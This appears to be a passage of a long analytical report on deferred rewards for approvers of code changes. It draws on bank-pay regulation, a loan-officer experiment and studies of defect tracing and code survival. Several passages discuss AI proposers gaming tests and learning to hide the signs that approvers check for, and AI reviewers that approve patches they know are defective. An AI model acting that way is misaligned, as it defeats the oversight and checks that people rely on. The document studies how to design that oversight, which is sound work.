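*Only Time Will Tell* proves that the cheapest contract for an employee who is indifferent to risk pays only for a record with the highest possible score. If the employee has no attractive job offers elsewhere, the contract pays the whole bonus on the single date that maximises informativeness after discounting at the rate *h*. For constant event rates, this gives the formula above.

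The best payment date is earlier when the approver has good outside offers. In the example with *h* = 0.02, the 20-month bonus is worth 1.25 times *k* to the approver. If the approver could get a package worth twice *k* elsewhere, the employer has to match it anyway, and a bonus of that size is a strong enough incentive even if it is withheld for less than nine months. The employer may also split the payment between two dates if much of the evidence arrives at a few distinct times. A shop might learn a lot in the week after a release and again when it closes its annual accounts. It could pay part of the bonus early, mainly to keep the approver from leaving, and the rest after the accounts close, mainly to give the approver a reason to be careful.

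The record with the highest score can include an early failure. In one of the paper's examples, short-term work succeeds half the time in every period. The long-term work that the employer wants succeeds a third of the time in the first period and five-ninths of the time in the second. The best two-period evidence of long-term work is therefore a failure followed by a success. Similarly, when tests can be gamed, a perfect pass rate on the first day can be weak evidence of good work, or even evidence against it. But the theory assumes that the employee can't manipulate the signals. Nobody should pay a bonus that requires an early failure, since an employee could cause one.

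More realistic assumptions lead to less extreme contracts. If the employee dislikes risk, or if there is a limit on how fast the employer can pay, the best contract pays on more dates and for a wider range of records. It also requires a better record for the same pay as time passes. With a payment limit, an employee whose first failure comes late enough may still receive something afterward. This seems a much better design than a single all-or-nothing date for an approver who could lose everything to one unlucky revert.

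### When someone else sets the minimum

Regulators, as well as employers, can decide how long to withhold a reward. After the 2008 financial crisis, they began to require banks to defer pay for a minimum period, reasoning that bankers would be more careful if their pay stayed at risk for longer. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) argue in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* that this reasoning overlooks the shareholders' role in writing bankers' contracts. In their model, shareholders expect a bailout if the bank fails, which lets them borrow cheaply and makes them want less risk management than society does. A deferral rule doesn't change that motive, and shareholders can respond to it by changing the size of the bonus or the fixed salary.

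The two-level example shows how such a rule can backfire. Suppose careful review is worth three times *k* to the shop and *h* is 0.02. Without the rule, the shop withholds the bonus for 20 months, spends 1.9 times *k* and gets careful review. A rule requiring 36 months raises the cost to 2.2 times *k*, which the shop will still pay. A rule requiring 60 months raises it to 3.3 times *k*, and the shop does better by accepting careless review, which needs only a flat salary and so costs no more under the rule.

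A binding minimum delay can help only when there are more than two levels of effort. For example, if the shop would pay the bonus after six months to get moderate care and after twelve months to get thorough care, a twelve-month minimum raises the cost of moderate care but not of thorough care, so the shop may switch to thorough care. A much longer minimum raises the cost of both, but it raises the cost of thorough care more because thorough care requires a larger bonus, which costs more to delay.

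Whether later pay goes with more care depends largely on the employee's outside offers. If those offers fix the value of the employee's package, the employer gets more care by making the same package depend on a longer record, and moderate deferral rules reliably increase effort. If outside offers are poor, the employer can also get more care by paying a bigger bonus, and the effect of a moderate rule depends on how quickly evidence accumulates at each level of effort. In the benchmark case with constant event rates, requiring a slightly longer deferral than the employer would choose has no effect, and requiring a longer one than that reduces effort. Very long minimum periods reduce effort in every version of the model.

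Adding a mandatory clawback of bonuses changes nothing in this model, because the employer already makes the bonus depend on the bank's survival. The clawback is useful only if it also covers base salary and the manager has good outside offers. The employer then can't arrange for careless work, because it can no longer offer a safe salary in place of the bonus.

In the 2015 model, a deferral rule increases diligence when the bank needs strong acquisition incentives, partly because the bank has to make any up-front bonus depend on later results. The rule tends to reduce diligence when acquisition incentives are weak, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that this includes banks where separate people handle acquisition and diligence. A software pipeline with a proposer and a dedicated approver divides the work the same way, so a customer or regulator who ordered the shop to defer its approvers'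 rewards might get less careful review.

These are predictions from theory, and von Thadden argues that general models of this kind can predict almost nothing without strong assumptions. He asks whether the paper amounts to advising regulators to stay away from incentive pay. The model doesn't support going that far, since moderate rules help in some cases. But the warning about long minimum periods holds under many more conditions than the case for moderate ones, because setting a helpful moderate period requires the regulator to know a lot about each group of employees.

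In a plain-language summary of the 2022 paper, Hoffmann and colleagues recommend starting with shareholders' incentives. When banks are required to fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money, the shareholders care more about losses, and they know better than a regulator how to pass that concern on to employees. The equivalent for the refund shop would be to make it pay for the harm its faulty refunds cause and let it choose its own outcome window.

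### When the approver is a model

Several of the assumptions fail if the approver is an AI model, starting with impatience. An employer has to estimate *h* for a human approver, who may have bills to pay or trouble borrowing. For a model in training, the developer sets *h* by choosing how much, if at all, the training algorithm discounts later rewards. If *h* is zero, the theory gives no reason to stop waiting while evidence is still coming in.

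The developer has other reasons to stop waiting, though. The model may keep making the same mistakes until the evidence reaches it, and a new model may replace it first. Suppose the evidence is useful only if it arrives while the model is still in service, and the developer wants to maximise the chance of that multiplied by the informativeness. The formula for the best date is then the same as before, with the replacement rate in place of *h*. For a model with an average service life of six months and *g* = 0.08, the best date comes at about five months.

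Pay negotiations have no counterpart either, because the operator bears the computing cost of a careful review and the model can't leave for a better offer. In the theory, the employer's wish to keep the bonus small and its need to match outside offers determine the payout date, but neither applies here. The theory also relies on bonuses because limited liability prevents an employee's pay from falling below zero, whereas a training reward can be negative.

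The theory also assumes that the employee knows the contract, anticipates its consequences and chooses a level of care once, at the start. A model in training makes many decisions and learns from rewards after they arrive. A deployed model with frozen weights doesn't learn from them, although its operator can still use the record to decide what the model may approve.

Informativeness still applies, because it depends on the record and not on what the approver wants. An operator can use it to judge how much a record shows, such as the 60-day one Meta checks for each runbook. At the event rates used here, two clean months have an informativeness of only 0.15 for a single change but 0.99 for 30 independent ones. However, even a careful approver would have two clean months on all 30 only 30% of the time. Allowing a few reverts, as Meta does, avoids disqualifying most of the good runbooks along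 with the bad ones.

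## What happened when lenders and bankers were paid on later results?

The closest human evidence on delayed rewards for approvers comes from loan officers. They approve or reject a file that somebody else prepared, and nobody knows until months later whether the borrower repaid. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper paid 206 officers from Indian banks to make more than 14,000 such decisions under different contracts.

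### An experiment with loan officers

The median officer was 35 and had ten years' experience. The files were real applications for unsecured small-business loans of about $3,000 to $10,000. The lender had already processed them, so the researchers knew which loans had gone bad and could pay the officers for results without waiting. Each session had six files: four loans repaid on schedule, one that had defaulted and one application the lender had turned down. The officers didn't know this mix.

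In each session, Cole and colleagues randomly assigned each officer one of three main contracts. The table lists the payments in rupees and the average results when payment was immediate. The officers typically earned about 125 rupees an hour.

| | Weak incentive | Strong incentive | Approval bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for approving a good loan | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Pay for approving a bad loan | 0 | −100 | 20 |
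| Pay for declining | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Good loans approved | 78% | 75% | 87% |
| Defaulting loans approved | 72% | 61% | 81% |
| Lender's profit per approved loan | $693 | $801 | $648 |

The contracts differ most in how much more an officer could earn by reading carefully. Under the weak incentive, an officer who approved all six files without opening them would earn 80 rupees, and one who judged every file correctly would earn 100. Under the strong incentive, the same two officers would earn 0 and 200. The contracts treated the application that the lender had turned down as a bad loan. Under the approval bonus, reading could not raise an officer's pay.

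With the strong incentive, the officers opened about 0.4 more sections of each file than with the weak one, where the average was about five. After adjusting for differences between officers, Cole and colleagues estimate that the officers approved 11 percentage points fewer of the loans that later defaulted, while their approval of good loans hardly changed. Profit per approved loan rose by $149 to $176, or up to 3% of the median loan. The drop in approvals of bad loans is less certain than the rise in effort, because it shrinks to 6 points and is no longer statistically significant when the comparison holds both the officer and the loan fixed.

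The approval bonus raised approvals by 8 points, among good and bad loans alike. It had no clear effect on profit per approved loan in the full sample, probably because most of the extra loans made money at interest rates of 15% to 30%. A software company can't count on similar profits to offset bad approvals, since one gamed change may cost more than many sound ones earn.

Even under the strong incentive, experienced professionals approved 61% of the loans that defaulted. The penalty gave them a reason to reject bad loans, but they couldn't always recognise one from the file. Officers on the approval bonus still declined 16% of files, although each refusal cost them 20 rupees. Cole and colleagues attribute this to concern for reputation and career, and they found that younger officers and those at private banks read more under any contract. Effort also varied more between people than between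 contracts. An officer at the 75th percentile of effort opened 45% more sections than one at the 25th, whereas moving from the weak to the strong incentive raised effort by 23% on the researchers' estimate. Choosing careful approvers may therefore matter more than refining their contracts.

### What three months' delay did

In some sessions, officers had to pay 3 rupees for each section beyond the basic details, out of a sum they could otherwise keep. The researchers compared officers in these sessions who were paid their earnings immediately with officers who were paid the same amount 90 days later. The loans' outcomes were already known, so the wait added no evidence about them. The experiment therefore measures the downside of delayed pay without the benefit of a longer period for observing outcomes.

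Delaying payment by 90 days eliminated all or nearly all of the extra effort that the stronger incentive produced. When payment was immediate, officers with the strong incentive opened 0.35 more sections per file than officers with the weak one. When payment came after 90 days, they opened 0.27 fewer. Holding the officer and the loan fixed, the difference was 0.25 more sections with immediate payment and 0.01 more with delayed payment.

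Ordinary interest rates can't explain such a response, because at those rates a three-month delay lowers a payment's value by only a few percent. The officers may have been short of cash, doubted that the money would arrive, or given little thought to small future sums. An employer who used bank interest rates to estimate its approvers' impatience would probably get a figure that is much too low.

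The effect on decisions is harder to see. Officers with the strong incentive approved 4.8 points fewer loans than those with the weak incentive when payment was immediate, and 2.1 points fewer when it was deferred. Their profit per approved loan was $40 higher with immediate payment and $60 lower with deferred payment, but both profit differences could easily be due to chance. Cole and colleagues conclude that the delay "dramatically reduces effort, and the profitability of lending", but their estimates support the claim about effort much better than the one about profit. The clearest fall in profit was $144 per approved loan, under the weak incentive.

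The officers with deferred pay read less but did not clearly become more willing to approve. This fits the refund shop's model, in which delaying every payment leaves the threshold for rejection unchanged but makes reading less worthwhile, because the effort comes now and the payment comes later.

Delay also reduced the harm done by approval bonuses. In the sessions where reading cost money, an immediate approval bonus lowered profit by $166 per approved loan relative to the weak incentive, while a deferred one lowered it by $55. The difference is of borderline statistical significance (*p* = 0.10), but an organization that can't avoid rewarding approvals might do less harm by deferring the bonus.

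### What a cap on losses did

Under the strong incentive, the 100-rupee penalty could reduce an officer's total earnings for the session to zero, but not below. To remove this limit on losses, the researchers gave some officers 200 rupees at the start, enough to cover the worst possible result, and let them keep whatever they didn't lose. This resembles a clawback of money already paid.

Officers with money to lose opened 0.56 extra sections per file, compared with 0.35 for officers without, and their approval rate was 3 percentage points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Profit per approved loan was nearly the same for the two groups, at $50 and $40 respectively above its level under the weak incentive. The paper's abstract lists both limited liability and deferral as features that weaken incentives, but the evidence for deferral is considerably stronger.

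The cap may have mattered little here because it seldom applied. An officer who approved every file would have broken even, so the cap protected only officers who did worse than that. In real lending, the loss on a single bad loan can exceed anything a bank could recover from the officer. The loss can also exceed what is recoverable when an approver's mistake takes down a payment system, so the experiment probably understates how much capped liability weakens such an approver's incentive.

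### Did the contract change how officers saw the risk?

While reading, officers also scored each applicant on 15 criteria. The scores didn't affect their pay, and the researchers reminded them that session staff never reviewed the scores. Overall ratings were still about 0.15 standard deviations more favourable under the approval bonus than under the weak incentive. In an earlier version of the paper, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013) reported that officers under permissive incentives rated loans as significantly less risky than "the same loans" under pay for performance.

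They suggest several possible reasons. Officers who read less find fewer faults. Some may have raised a score to make it look consistent with an approval they had already decided on. Others may have persuaded themselves that the loans were good, because they didn't like to think they were approving bad ones. In each case, a manager who read only the ratings would think the loans were safer when they were riskier.

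This would mean that a software approver's stated reasons can't serve as an independent check on its decisions. An approver rewarded for approving might write "low risk, well tested" and believe it. The shop would need a second assessment from a reviewer who gains nothing from the decision.

The finding is fragile, however. In the most direct test of whether the same officer rates the same loan differently, which holds both the loan and the officer fixed, the estimated inflation falls to almost zero (0.006 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.04). Approvals still rose by 8 points in the equivalent comparison. If this estimate is right, the officers described the risk much as before and approved the loans anyway, like the AI reviewers that identified a defect and then accepted the patch. Written reasons would then be useful, because the shop could look for approvals that contradict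 them. The experiment doesn't establish whether the officers inflated their ratings, so a shop would do well to record the approver's reasons before the decision and compare some of them with a disinterested reviewer's.

### Britain's rules for bankers' bonuses

Regulators have imposed much longer delays on senior bankers. The UK's post-2008 rules cover "material risk takers", employees whose work can significantly affect a bank's risks. *CP16/24* (2024), a consultation paper from the UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, describes the history of these rules. The first version required banks to defer part of each bonus for at least three years. Rules made in 2015 raised the minimum to seven years for senior managers and five for risk managers, because regulators thought the consequences of risky decisions took about that long to appear.

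Under the regime, a bank can reduce or cancel a deferred bonus before paying it, which regulators call "malus", or claw it back afterwards. Clawback is possible for five to seven years from the award, so it outlasts much of the deferral. At least half of a bonus must also be in shares or similar instruments, which lose value if the bank does badly.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) explains that in October 2025 the regulators cut the minimum deferral to four years for everyone covered. For the best-paid senior managers, the wait for a full bonus fell from eight years to four. The eight years included up to a year in which they could not sell their shares. These managers can now receive deferred pay in instalments from the first year instead of the third. Banks could apply the new deferral rules at once, including to unpaid bonuses from earlier years. According to the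 law firm A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform significant flexibility unlocked*, the rules became mandatory on 1 January 2026 for banks whose performance year is the calendar year.

The change is larger than it looks from the headline figures. Under the old rules, a bank deferred £600,000 of a senior manager's £1 million bonus. If it paid this in equal yearly instalments from year three to year seven, £480,000 was still unpaid just after the third anniversary. The new rules require the bank to defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, or £468,000 in total. If it pays this in four equal yearly instalments, only £117,000 is still unpaid after three years.

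The regulators gave several reasons. Banks had complained that long deferrals made it hard to recruit from countries and industries without them, and a single period is simpler to administer. The regulators also had reports from large banks for 2018 to 2022, in which 70% of adverse events came to light within four years of the decision behind them, but fewer than half within three. Some respondents had asked for a three-year minimum, which would have missed the many events discovered in the fourth year.

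The Prudential Regulation Authority describes these figures as indicative because its staff had to match records and make assumptions. They may also be too optimistic, because the data can't include events that nobody had discovered yet. For example, British banks were still paying fines and compensation between 2011 and 2017 for mis-selling of payment protection insurance that had been under way at least a decade earlier.

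The regulators expect clawback, and a freeze on payments to anyone under investigation, to deal with problems that surface late. They also expect shorter deferral to encourage banks to shift pay from salaries back into bonuses, which banks can reduce more easily. Banks' past use of such powers gives some reason to doubt these expectations. In 80% of the risk events for which a bank applied malus to some employees, no senior manager lost any pay. Senior managers can therefore keep all their pay even when a bad outcome comes to light within the window. The new rules require banks to consider cutting the pay of more senior managers, but leave the decision to the banks.

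### Measured effects on pay and risk

The best evidence on longer deferral is about its effect on pay. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) used confidential data on six major UK banks from 2014 to 2019. The longer deferral periods took effect in 2016 and applied to only some risk takers at each bank, so the rest served as a comparison group.

Total pay rose more for the affected group, as it would if banks compensated people for waiting. Some banks had been deferring a larger share of bonuses than the rules required. This voluntary extra had averaged only about 5% of bonuses, and it nearly halved for affected staff. The results are suggestive but not conclusive, because a new regime of personal accountability for senior managers began in the same year and the data don't record promotions. However, pay also rose for affected staff outside that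 regime, so the regime is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Sakalauskaite and Harris found no fall in the ratio of bonuses to fixed pay around the 2016 change, although the regulators cite their study as evidence that longer deferral pushed pay from bonuses into salaries. The study did find a shift towards fixed pay, but it came from a separate rule, since abolished, that capped bonuses at twice fixed pay. So this argument for shorter deferral is weaker than the consultation paper implies.

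*Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) measured risk-taking, which the previous study did not, by examining the UK's first pay code of 2010. Afterwards, both banks and other UK companies contributed more to systemic risk (the danger that trouble at one firm spreads through the financial system), but the increase was smaller for banks. More chief executives also left UK banks without being forced out. The study is probably the best evidence that such rules reduced risk in practice, but the code introduced several requirements at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of deferral. Other changes after the crisis may also have affected banks differently from other companies. In a conference presentation, Yerramilli (2025) lists this study among those with such confounding effects.

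Sakalauskaite and Harris summarise two further studies. Cerasi and colleagues (2020) found some evidence that chief executives' pay became more sensitive to risk in countries that adopted international pay standards, which is a change in incentives but not yet in behaviour. Harris and colleagues (2020) found in a laboratory experiment that malus can curb the incentive to take excessive risks. None of this work isolates the effect of deferral or clawback on the risks that bankers take in real banks. A shop that copied the UK's rules could expect its approvers to want more pay for waiting, but it would have much less reason to expect more careful reviews.

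### How far the analogy goes

Loan outcomes are unusually clear. The lender in the experiment counted a loan as bad once the borrower had missed two or more monthly payments and was at least 60 days overdue, and more than 90% of defaults came in the first five months. A careful officer could still be unlucky, but each default could be traced to one loan and one decision. In the refund shop's model, this means a detection rate close to 1. By contrast, several recent changes may be involved when a software service fails, and some gamed changes never cause a visible failure.

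The officers were also impatient, as people usually are. Their effort collapsed when their pay was delayed by 90 days, which is a warning for any organization whose approvers are employees. This result is weak evidence about a model in training, because the model's developer decides how much a late reward counts. The officers' accuracy also did not improve over repeated sessions, whereas training is meant to change a model's decisions.

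The largest difference between this experiment and the approval of AI-proposed changes is probably the proposer. Many of the loan applicants were seeking their first formal loan, and none could practise against the officers' 15 criteria. Their files were also fixed before the experiment began. Loans that defaulted had tended to come from younger businesses with lower revenue and heavier debt payments relative to income, and the officers' decisions could not remove those signs from the files. An AI trained on approvals gets thousands of attempts and can learn to remove whatever signs the approver looks for. The approver could then read as diligently as the officers with the strongest incentive and still catch fewer bad changes.

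## Which outcomes show up after deployment, and how noisy are they?

A lender can judge a loan approval by whether the loan defaults, but the refund shop has to judge a code approval from records that people mostly keep for other purposes: production incidents, reverts, follow-up bug fixes, and the history of how long the approved code lasts before somebody changes it.

### Incidents and regressions

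People open an incident report only when a failure seems bad enough to need one. Engineers may know within minutes that a change has crashed the refund page, but a change that pays some customers a cent too little may never be reported. Failures also have causes other than recent changes, such as a surge of traffic or a payment provider that alters its data format. *Predicting Defective Visual Code Changes in a Multi-Language AAA Video Game Project* (2023) warns that tracing defects with outside causes back to a code change puts the blame on unrelated changes.

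Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, keeps unusually good records of a related outcome, regressions, and links them to the revisions (its word for proposed changes) that caused them. In *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues (2026) found that 25.6% of the revisions in their dataset had caused a known regression. The dataset excluded revisions that were abandoned, skipped review or had no bug report, so the figure doesn't describe all Firefox changes. Most of these regressions are presumably much less serious than an outage.

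A shop that counts repairs instead of failures has to wait longer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how bugs in operating-system kernels are found and fixed, measured the time from a bug's first observed crash to its patch. The median was 35 days and the mean 138, and 13% of the bugs took more than a year. These figures exclude unfixed bugs. A three-week outcome window would miss more than half of these fixes even if every bug first crashed on the first day of the window.

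### Reverts and follow-up fixes

A revert can come very quickly, because undoing a change is usually easier than repairing it. But developers often fix a fault with a new change instead, especially once other code depends on the old one. They also revert changes that work. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) does not use reverts as a main outcome for agents' pull requests, because a revert may come from a redesign or other routine maintenance.

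Follow-up fixes reveal more faults, but someone has to check what each one fixed. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for fixes within 30 days of 4,505 merged pull requests from coding agents. They first counted a later pull request as a candidate if it was labelled a fix and edited at least one of the same files, ignoring files such as changelogs. By this rule, 22.9% of the agents' pull requests needed fixing. People and a language model then checked whether each candidate repaired something the earlier change had broken, and the figure fell to 4.5%.

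The simple rule would have blamed about 19% of the pull requests that had no verified fix. In the refund shop's starting case, a false-blame rate that high would make the approver reject almost any change that looked slightly suspicious. Checking the candidates avoids most of this false blame. A person checked a sample of the fixes that the language model confirmed, and about 90% were real. Half of the fixes found within 30 days came in the first week. The method can't find fixes made after 30 days or in a different file.

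Over a shared period, 3.7% of agents' pull requests and 2.3% of people's had a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents.

### How long the code survives

Survival data exist for every approved change, but they are the least direct evidence of the four. A gamed change survives if nobody looks at it again, and good code is removed when developers add features or tidy files.

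Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked the lines that agents and people added to 182 open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. They recorded whether a later commit (a saved set of changes) altered or deleted each line, and what that commit was for. Within repositories, agents' lines changed at 1.11 times the rate of people's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.45, so there was no clear difference. In the raw totals, 75.8% of agents' lines survived, compared with 65.6% of people's, probably in part because the agents' lines were newer.

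The reasons for the changes did differ. Corrective commits, which are mostly bug fixes, changed agents' lines at 1.49 times the rate for people's lines (interval 1.05 to 2.12). By 180 days after merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. For reverts the ratio was 1.42, but the interval ran from 0.57 to 3.54, so even 182 repositories weren't enough to show whether agents' code gets reverted more. A security scanner also raised 1.14 times as many warnings per line on agents' code as on people's. The scan covers the code as it was when merged, so its results don't depend on someone later noticing a fault.

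Xia and Miller also found that agents' code needed more maintenance, relative to people's, in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. Each ten-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with an increase of about 6% in the ratio of agents' maintenance to people's. This is only weak evidence that approvers catch bad code, because the maintenance measure includes every kind of modification and the unreviewed share includes people's pull requests as well as agents'. The six project characteristics in the model together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

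### The same code, measured 88 ways

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much results like these depend on the method. They ran 88 survival analyses on a different body of code, 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests. Among other choices, the analyses differed in how they followed a line as the file around it changed, whether they counted each line or each pull request once, and whether they compared code within or across repositories.

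Half of the analyses covered agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot. The agents' code lasted longer than people's in 24 of these 44 analyses and changed sooner in one, while the other 19 found no difference. The other half covered Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks, and 40 of those 44 found no difference.

The result for Devin depended heavily on the assumption that every line was independent. Under that assumption, its code changed sooner in 15 of the 22 comparisons across repositories. But a single commit often changes many lines of one repository at once, and only 3 of the 15 results remained after the researchers accounted for this. In one model, this correction raised the standard error from 0.008 to 0.38, which means the original confidence interval was almost 50 times too narrow.

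Simpler measurement choices also affected the results. Some tools track a line by its number, which shifts when someone inserts code above it. In a manual check, only 36% of the modifications reported this way were real, compared with 99% for a method that tracks the line itself. Including third-party and generated code, most of it in one bundled file, raised the modification rate for people's lines from 30% to 50%. An organization building its own survival score could easily make either mistake.

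Rahman and colleagues also applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data. They too found no significant difference in overall modification. The ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 when they labelled commits with keyword rules first and 1.37 when they used language models, but neither differed significantly from 1. The language models agreed with human labels much better than the keyword rules did, so the 1.37 deserves more weight. However, after correcting for labelling errors, they found no clear difference in the share of modifications that fixed defects.

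Agents' code probably needs somewhat more fixing, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a similar ratio using a quite different method. But the absolute difference in both studies is only between one and two percentage points, so a team's choice of labels could hide or reverse it.

### Outcomes that nobody knows yet

Mozilla's 25.6% is probably an undercount because, as Kucera and colleagues point out, people may not yet have found the regressions in recent revisions. Suppose that at the end of June the shop finds six bad outcomes among 100 changes from January, but only two among 100 from June. The June changes have had less than a month to fail, so the shop can't conclude from these counts who approved more carefully. Statisticians call the changes with no recorded fault right-censored, because the shop knows how long each has lasted so far but not whether it will fail later. The shop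 should compare changes at the same age, or use survival methods that count each change only for the time it has been observed.

Researchers who train models to predict defective changes also have to wait to learn which changes were defective, a delay they call verification latency. *IRJIT* (2022) describes the usual solution. A change is labeled defective as soon as someone finds a defect in it, and clean if no one finds one within a fixed waiting time. If a defect turns up later, the label changes to defective. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes a 2019 study by Cabral and colleagues in which defects took from one day to over 11 years to find, with medians typically close to or below 90 days. Cabral and colleagues considered 90 days a good compromise for the waiting time. In a project whose median is 90 days, half of the defective changes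 would at first be labeled clean.

Waiting until every record is old enough can introduce another bias. When Rahman and colleagues kept only the pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up, they lost 62% of Devin's lines, and Devin's modification rate rose from 0.90 to 1.70 times the human rate. The increase was caused by the change in which pull requests were included, not by the longer follow-up.

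Some defects stay hidden for much longer than any practical deferral or clawback window. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, analysed 125,183 Linux kernel bugs for which the developer who wrote the fix had named the commit that introduced the bug. The median time from introduction to fix was 0.7 years, the mean was 2.1 years, and 13.5% of the bugs lasted more than five years. One memory-management bug survived for 19 years because it took about 20 minutes of a particular stress test to trigger. For security bugs, *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites a 2017 study by Li and Paxson, which calculated the median bug lifespan for each project and found that the median across projects was 438 days.

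Qu found that 69% of the kernel bugs introduced in 2022 were found within a year, compared with none of those from 2010. Detection may well have improved, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement. Bugs from 2022 that are still hidden aren't in the data, and each one found later will lower the 69%. The zero for 2010 probably reflects record-keeping, since developers then seldom recorded which commit had introduced the bug they were fixing. Since 2005, only about 28% of the kernel commits that mention a fix have included that information.

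Other software shows a similar pattern. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) found that developers fix many faults on the same day or within a week, while most of the rest last for months or years. The refund shop could learn a lot in its first week and then very little for a long time. A gamed refund fix may be discovered sooner than most kernel bugs because it gives wrong answers on ordinary purchases.

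The detection rate also depends on how hard people look. *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs coding agents find with those maintainers fix, measures time in bug-fixing commits instead of days. A falling fix rate can mean that few bugs remain or that maintainers are putting less work into fixing them. If the shop's developers spend a quarter building a new product, all of its approvers will appear to improve.

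### Tracing a fault to the change that caused it

Once the shop knows about a fault, it still has to trace the fault to an approval. The standard method is SZZ, named after its inventors' initials. It starts from the commit that fixed the bug, finds the earlier commit that last touched each line the fix changed or deleted, and reports those earlier commits as the source of the bug.

This can easily go wrong. If somebody reformatted the rounding code after the bad change, basic SZZ identifies the reformatting as the cause. If the fix only adds a missing check for refunds in euros, there is no old line to look up. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tests four SZZ tools, in nine configurations, on artificial project histories built to isolate such conditions. In 14 of the histories, the bug was an omission or deletion and the fix only added code. No configuration identified any commit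 in those 14.

The older tools make many mistakes on real projects. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) compared the tools' results with the bug-introducing commits that Linux developers had named. Basic SZZ had a precision of 0.42, so 58% of the commits it flagged had not introduced the bug. *AgentSZZ* (2026) estimates that this kind of lookup can't reach nearly a quarter of bug-introducing commits.

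AI agents identify bug-introducing commits much more accurately than earlier methods. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026), an agent achieved an F1 score of up to 0.86 on Linux bugs, where the best earlier method had scored 0.62. F1 combines the share of flagged commits that did introduce a bug with the share of bug-introducing commits found, and has a maximum of 1. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 79 Java bugs and let it search each project's history freely. It scored 0.77, higher than all ten earlier tools. In about 80% of runs, it reviewed the list of past commits before examining individual changes, whereas SZZ starts from the lines changed by the fix.

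Some of Claude Code's apparent mistakes were errors or ambiguities in the reference answers, and its score rose to 0.94 after the researchers corrected the dataset. The corrected score may be slightly too high, because they found these problems by analyzing Claude Code's failures. Still, it looks like a software team can now greatly reduce wrong attribution by paying for a proper investigation. Kondo and colleagues capped each attempt at ten minutes and about five dollars. Better tracing lowers the false-blame rate, but it can't detect faults that nobody has noticed, because all of these methods start from a known fix.

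### How many approvals it takes to judge an approver

Suppose 1% of one approver's approvals cause a regression and 2% of another's do. The shop wants to tell them apart with the usual standards: a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of approvals it needs from each is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

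where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. At 20 approvals per working day, this takes more than five months, plus the outcome window for the last of them. With only 100 approvals each, the worse approver would have an equal or better record 39% of the time.

This assumes perfect records. The table shows what happens if the shop misses some regressions or wrongly records bad outcomes against sound changes.

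| Quality of the records | Recorded bad outcomes | Approvals needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 60% of regressions detected | 0.6% and 1.2% | 3,900 |
| All detected, 5% false blame | 5.95% and 6.9% | 10,500 |
| 60% detected, 5% false blame | 5.55% and 6.1% | 28,500 |

False blame does more damage than missed detection here, because it adds nearly the same number of bad marks to both records and makes the real difference harder to see. A team with a limited budget for record-keeping should probably check the bad outcomes it already has before looking for more.

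The calculation also assumes that the approvals are independent and that both approvers see similar changes. Approvals are not independent when one faulty release damages many records at once, much as one commit changed many lines in Rahman and colleagues' data. The approvers do not see similar changes if the shop sends its riskiest ones to its best approver, who may then have the worst record. Assigning changes at random solves this second problem, though the shop may not want to assign changes to its payment code that way.

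Common outcomes need much smaller samples. If one approver had Mozilla's regression rate of 25.6% and another had half that, about 145 approvals each would be enough to tell them apart. Pooling approvers also increases the sample, so an organisation can learn from its records which review process works better long before it can rank individual approvers. Kucera and colleagues used about 66,000 Firefox revisions to compare ways of assigning reviews, and found fewer regressions when authors sent a revision to a group of reviewers instead of to a named person.

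### Scoring a single decision

Suppose 20 of 1,000 approvals are for gamed changes, the detection rate is 60%, and the false-blame rate is 5%. The shop would record bad outcomes for 12 of the gamed changes and 49 of the 980 sound ones, so about four out of five bad marks would be for approvals of sound changes. If the shop investigated every bad mark and cleared nine out of ten of the sound changes among them, about 17 marks would remain, of which 12 would be deserved.

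A penalty based on single outcomes can still give an approver the right incentive if they care about the average penalty, because a gamed change is 12 times as likely to draw one as a sound change. But for someone who handles a few hundred changes a year, most of the penalties may come from bad luck, and they could reasonably object to losing pay over it. It seems better to treat one bad outcome as a reason to reopen the case and ask what the approver could have seen at the time. A single clean outcome is even weaker evidence, lowering the chance that the change was gamed from 2% to a little under 1%.

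### When several changes ship together

If ten changes go out in one release and the refund page breaks, the shop may not know which change caused it. Blaming all ten approvals raises the false-blame rate. If each change has a 1% chance of breaking something, a sound change in a release of ten ships with at least one bad change about 9% of the time. In a release of 24, the figure is 21%, and the approver in the starting case would reject everything. Splitting the penalty equally makes it too weak to deter a bad approval. If a penalty of 5 is split ten ways, each approver loses 0.5, which is less than the reward of 1 for approving the bad change.

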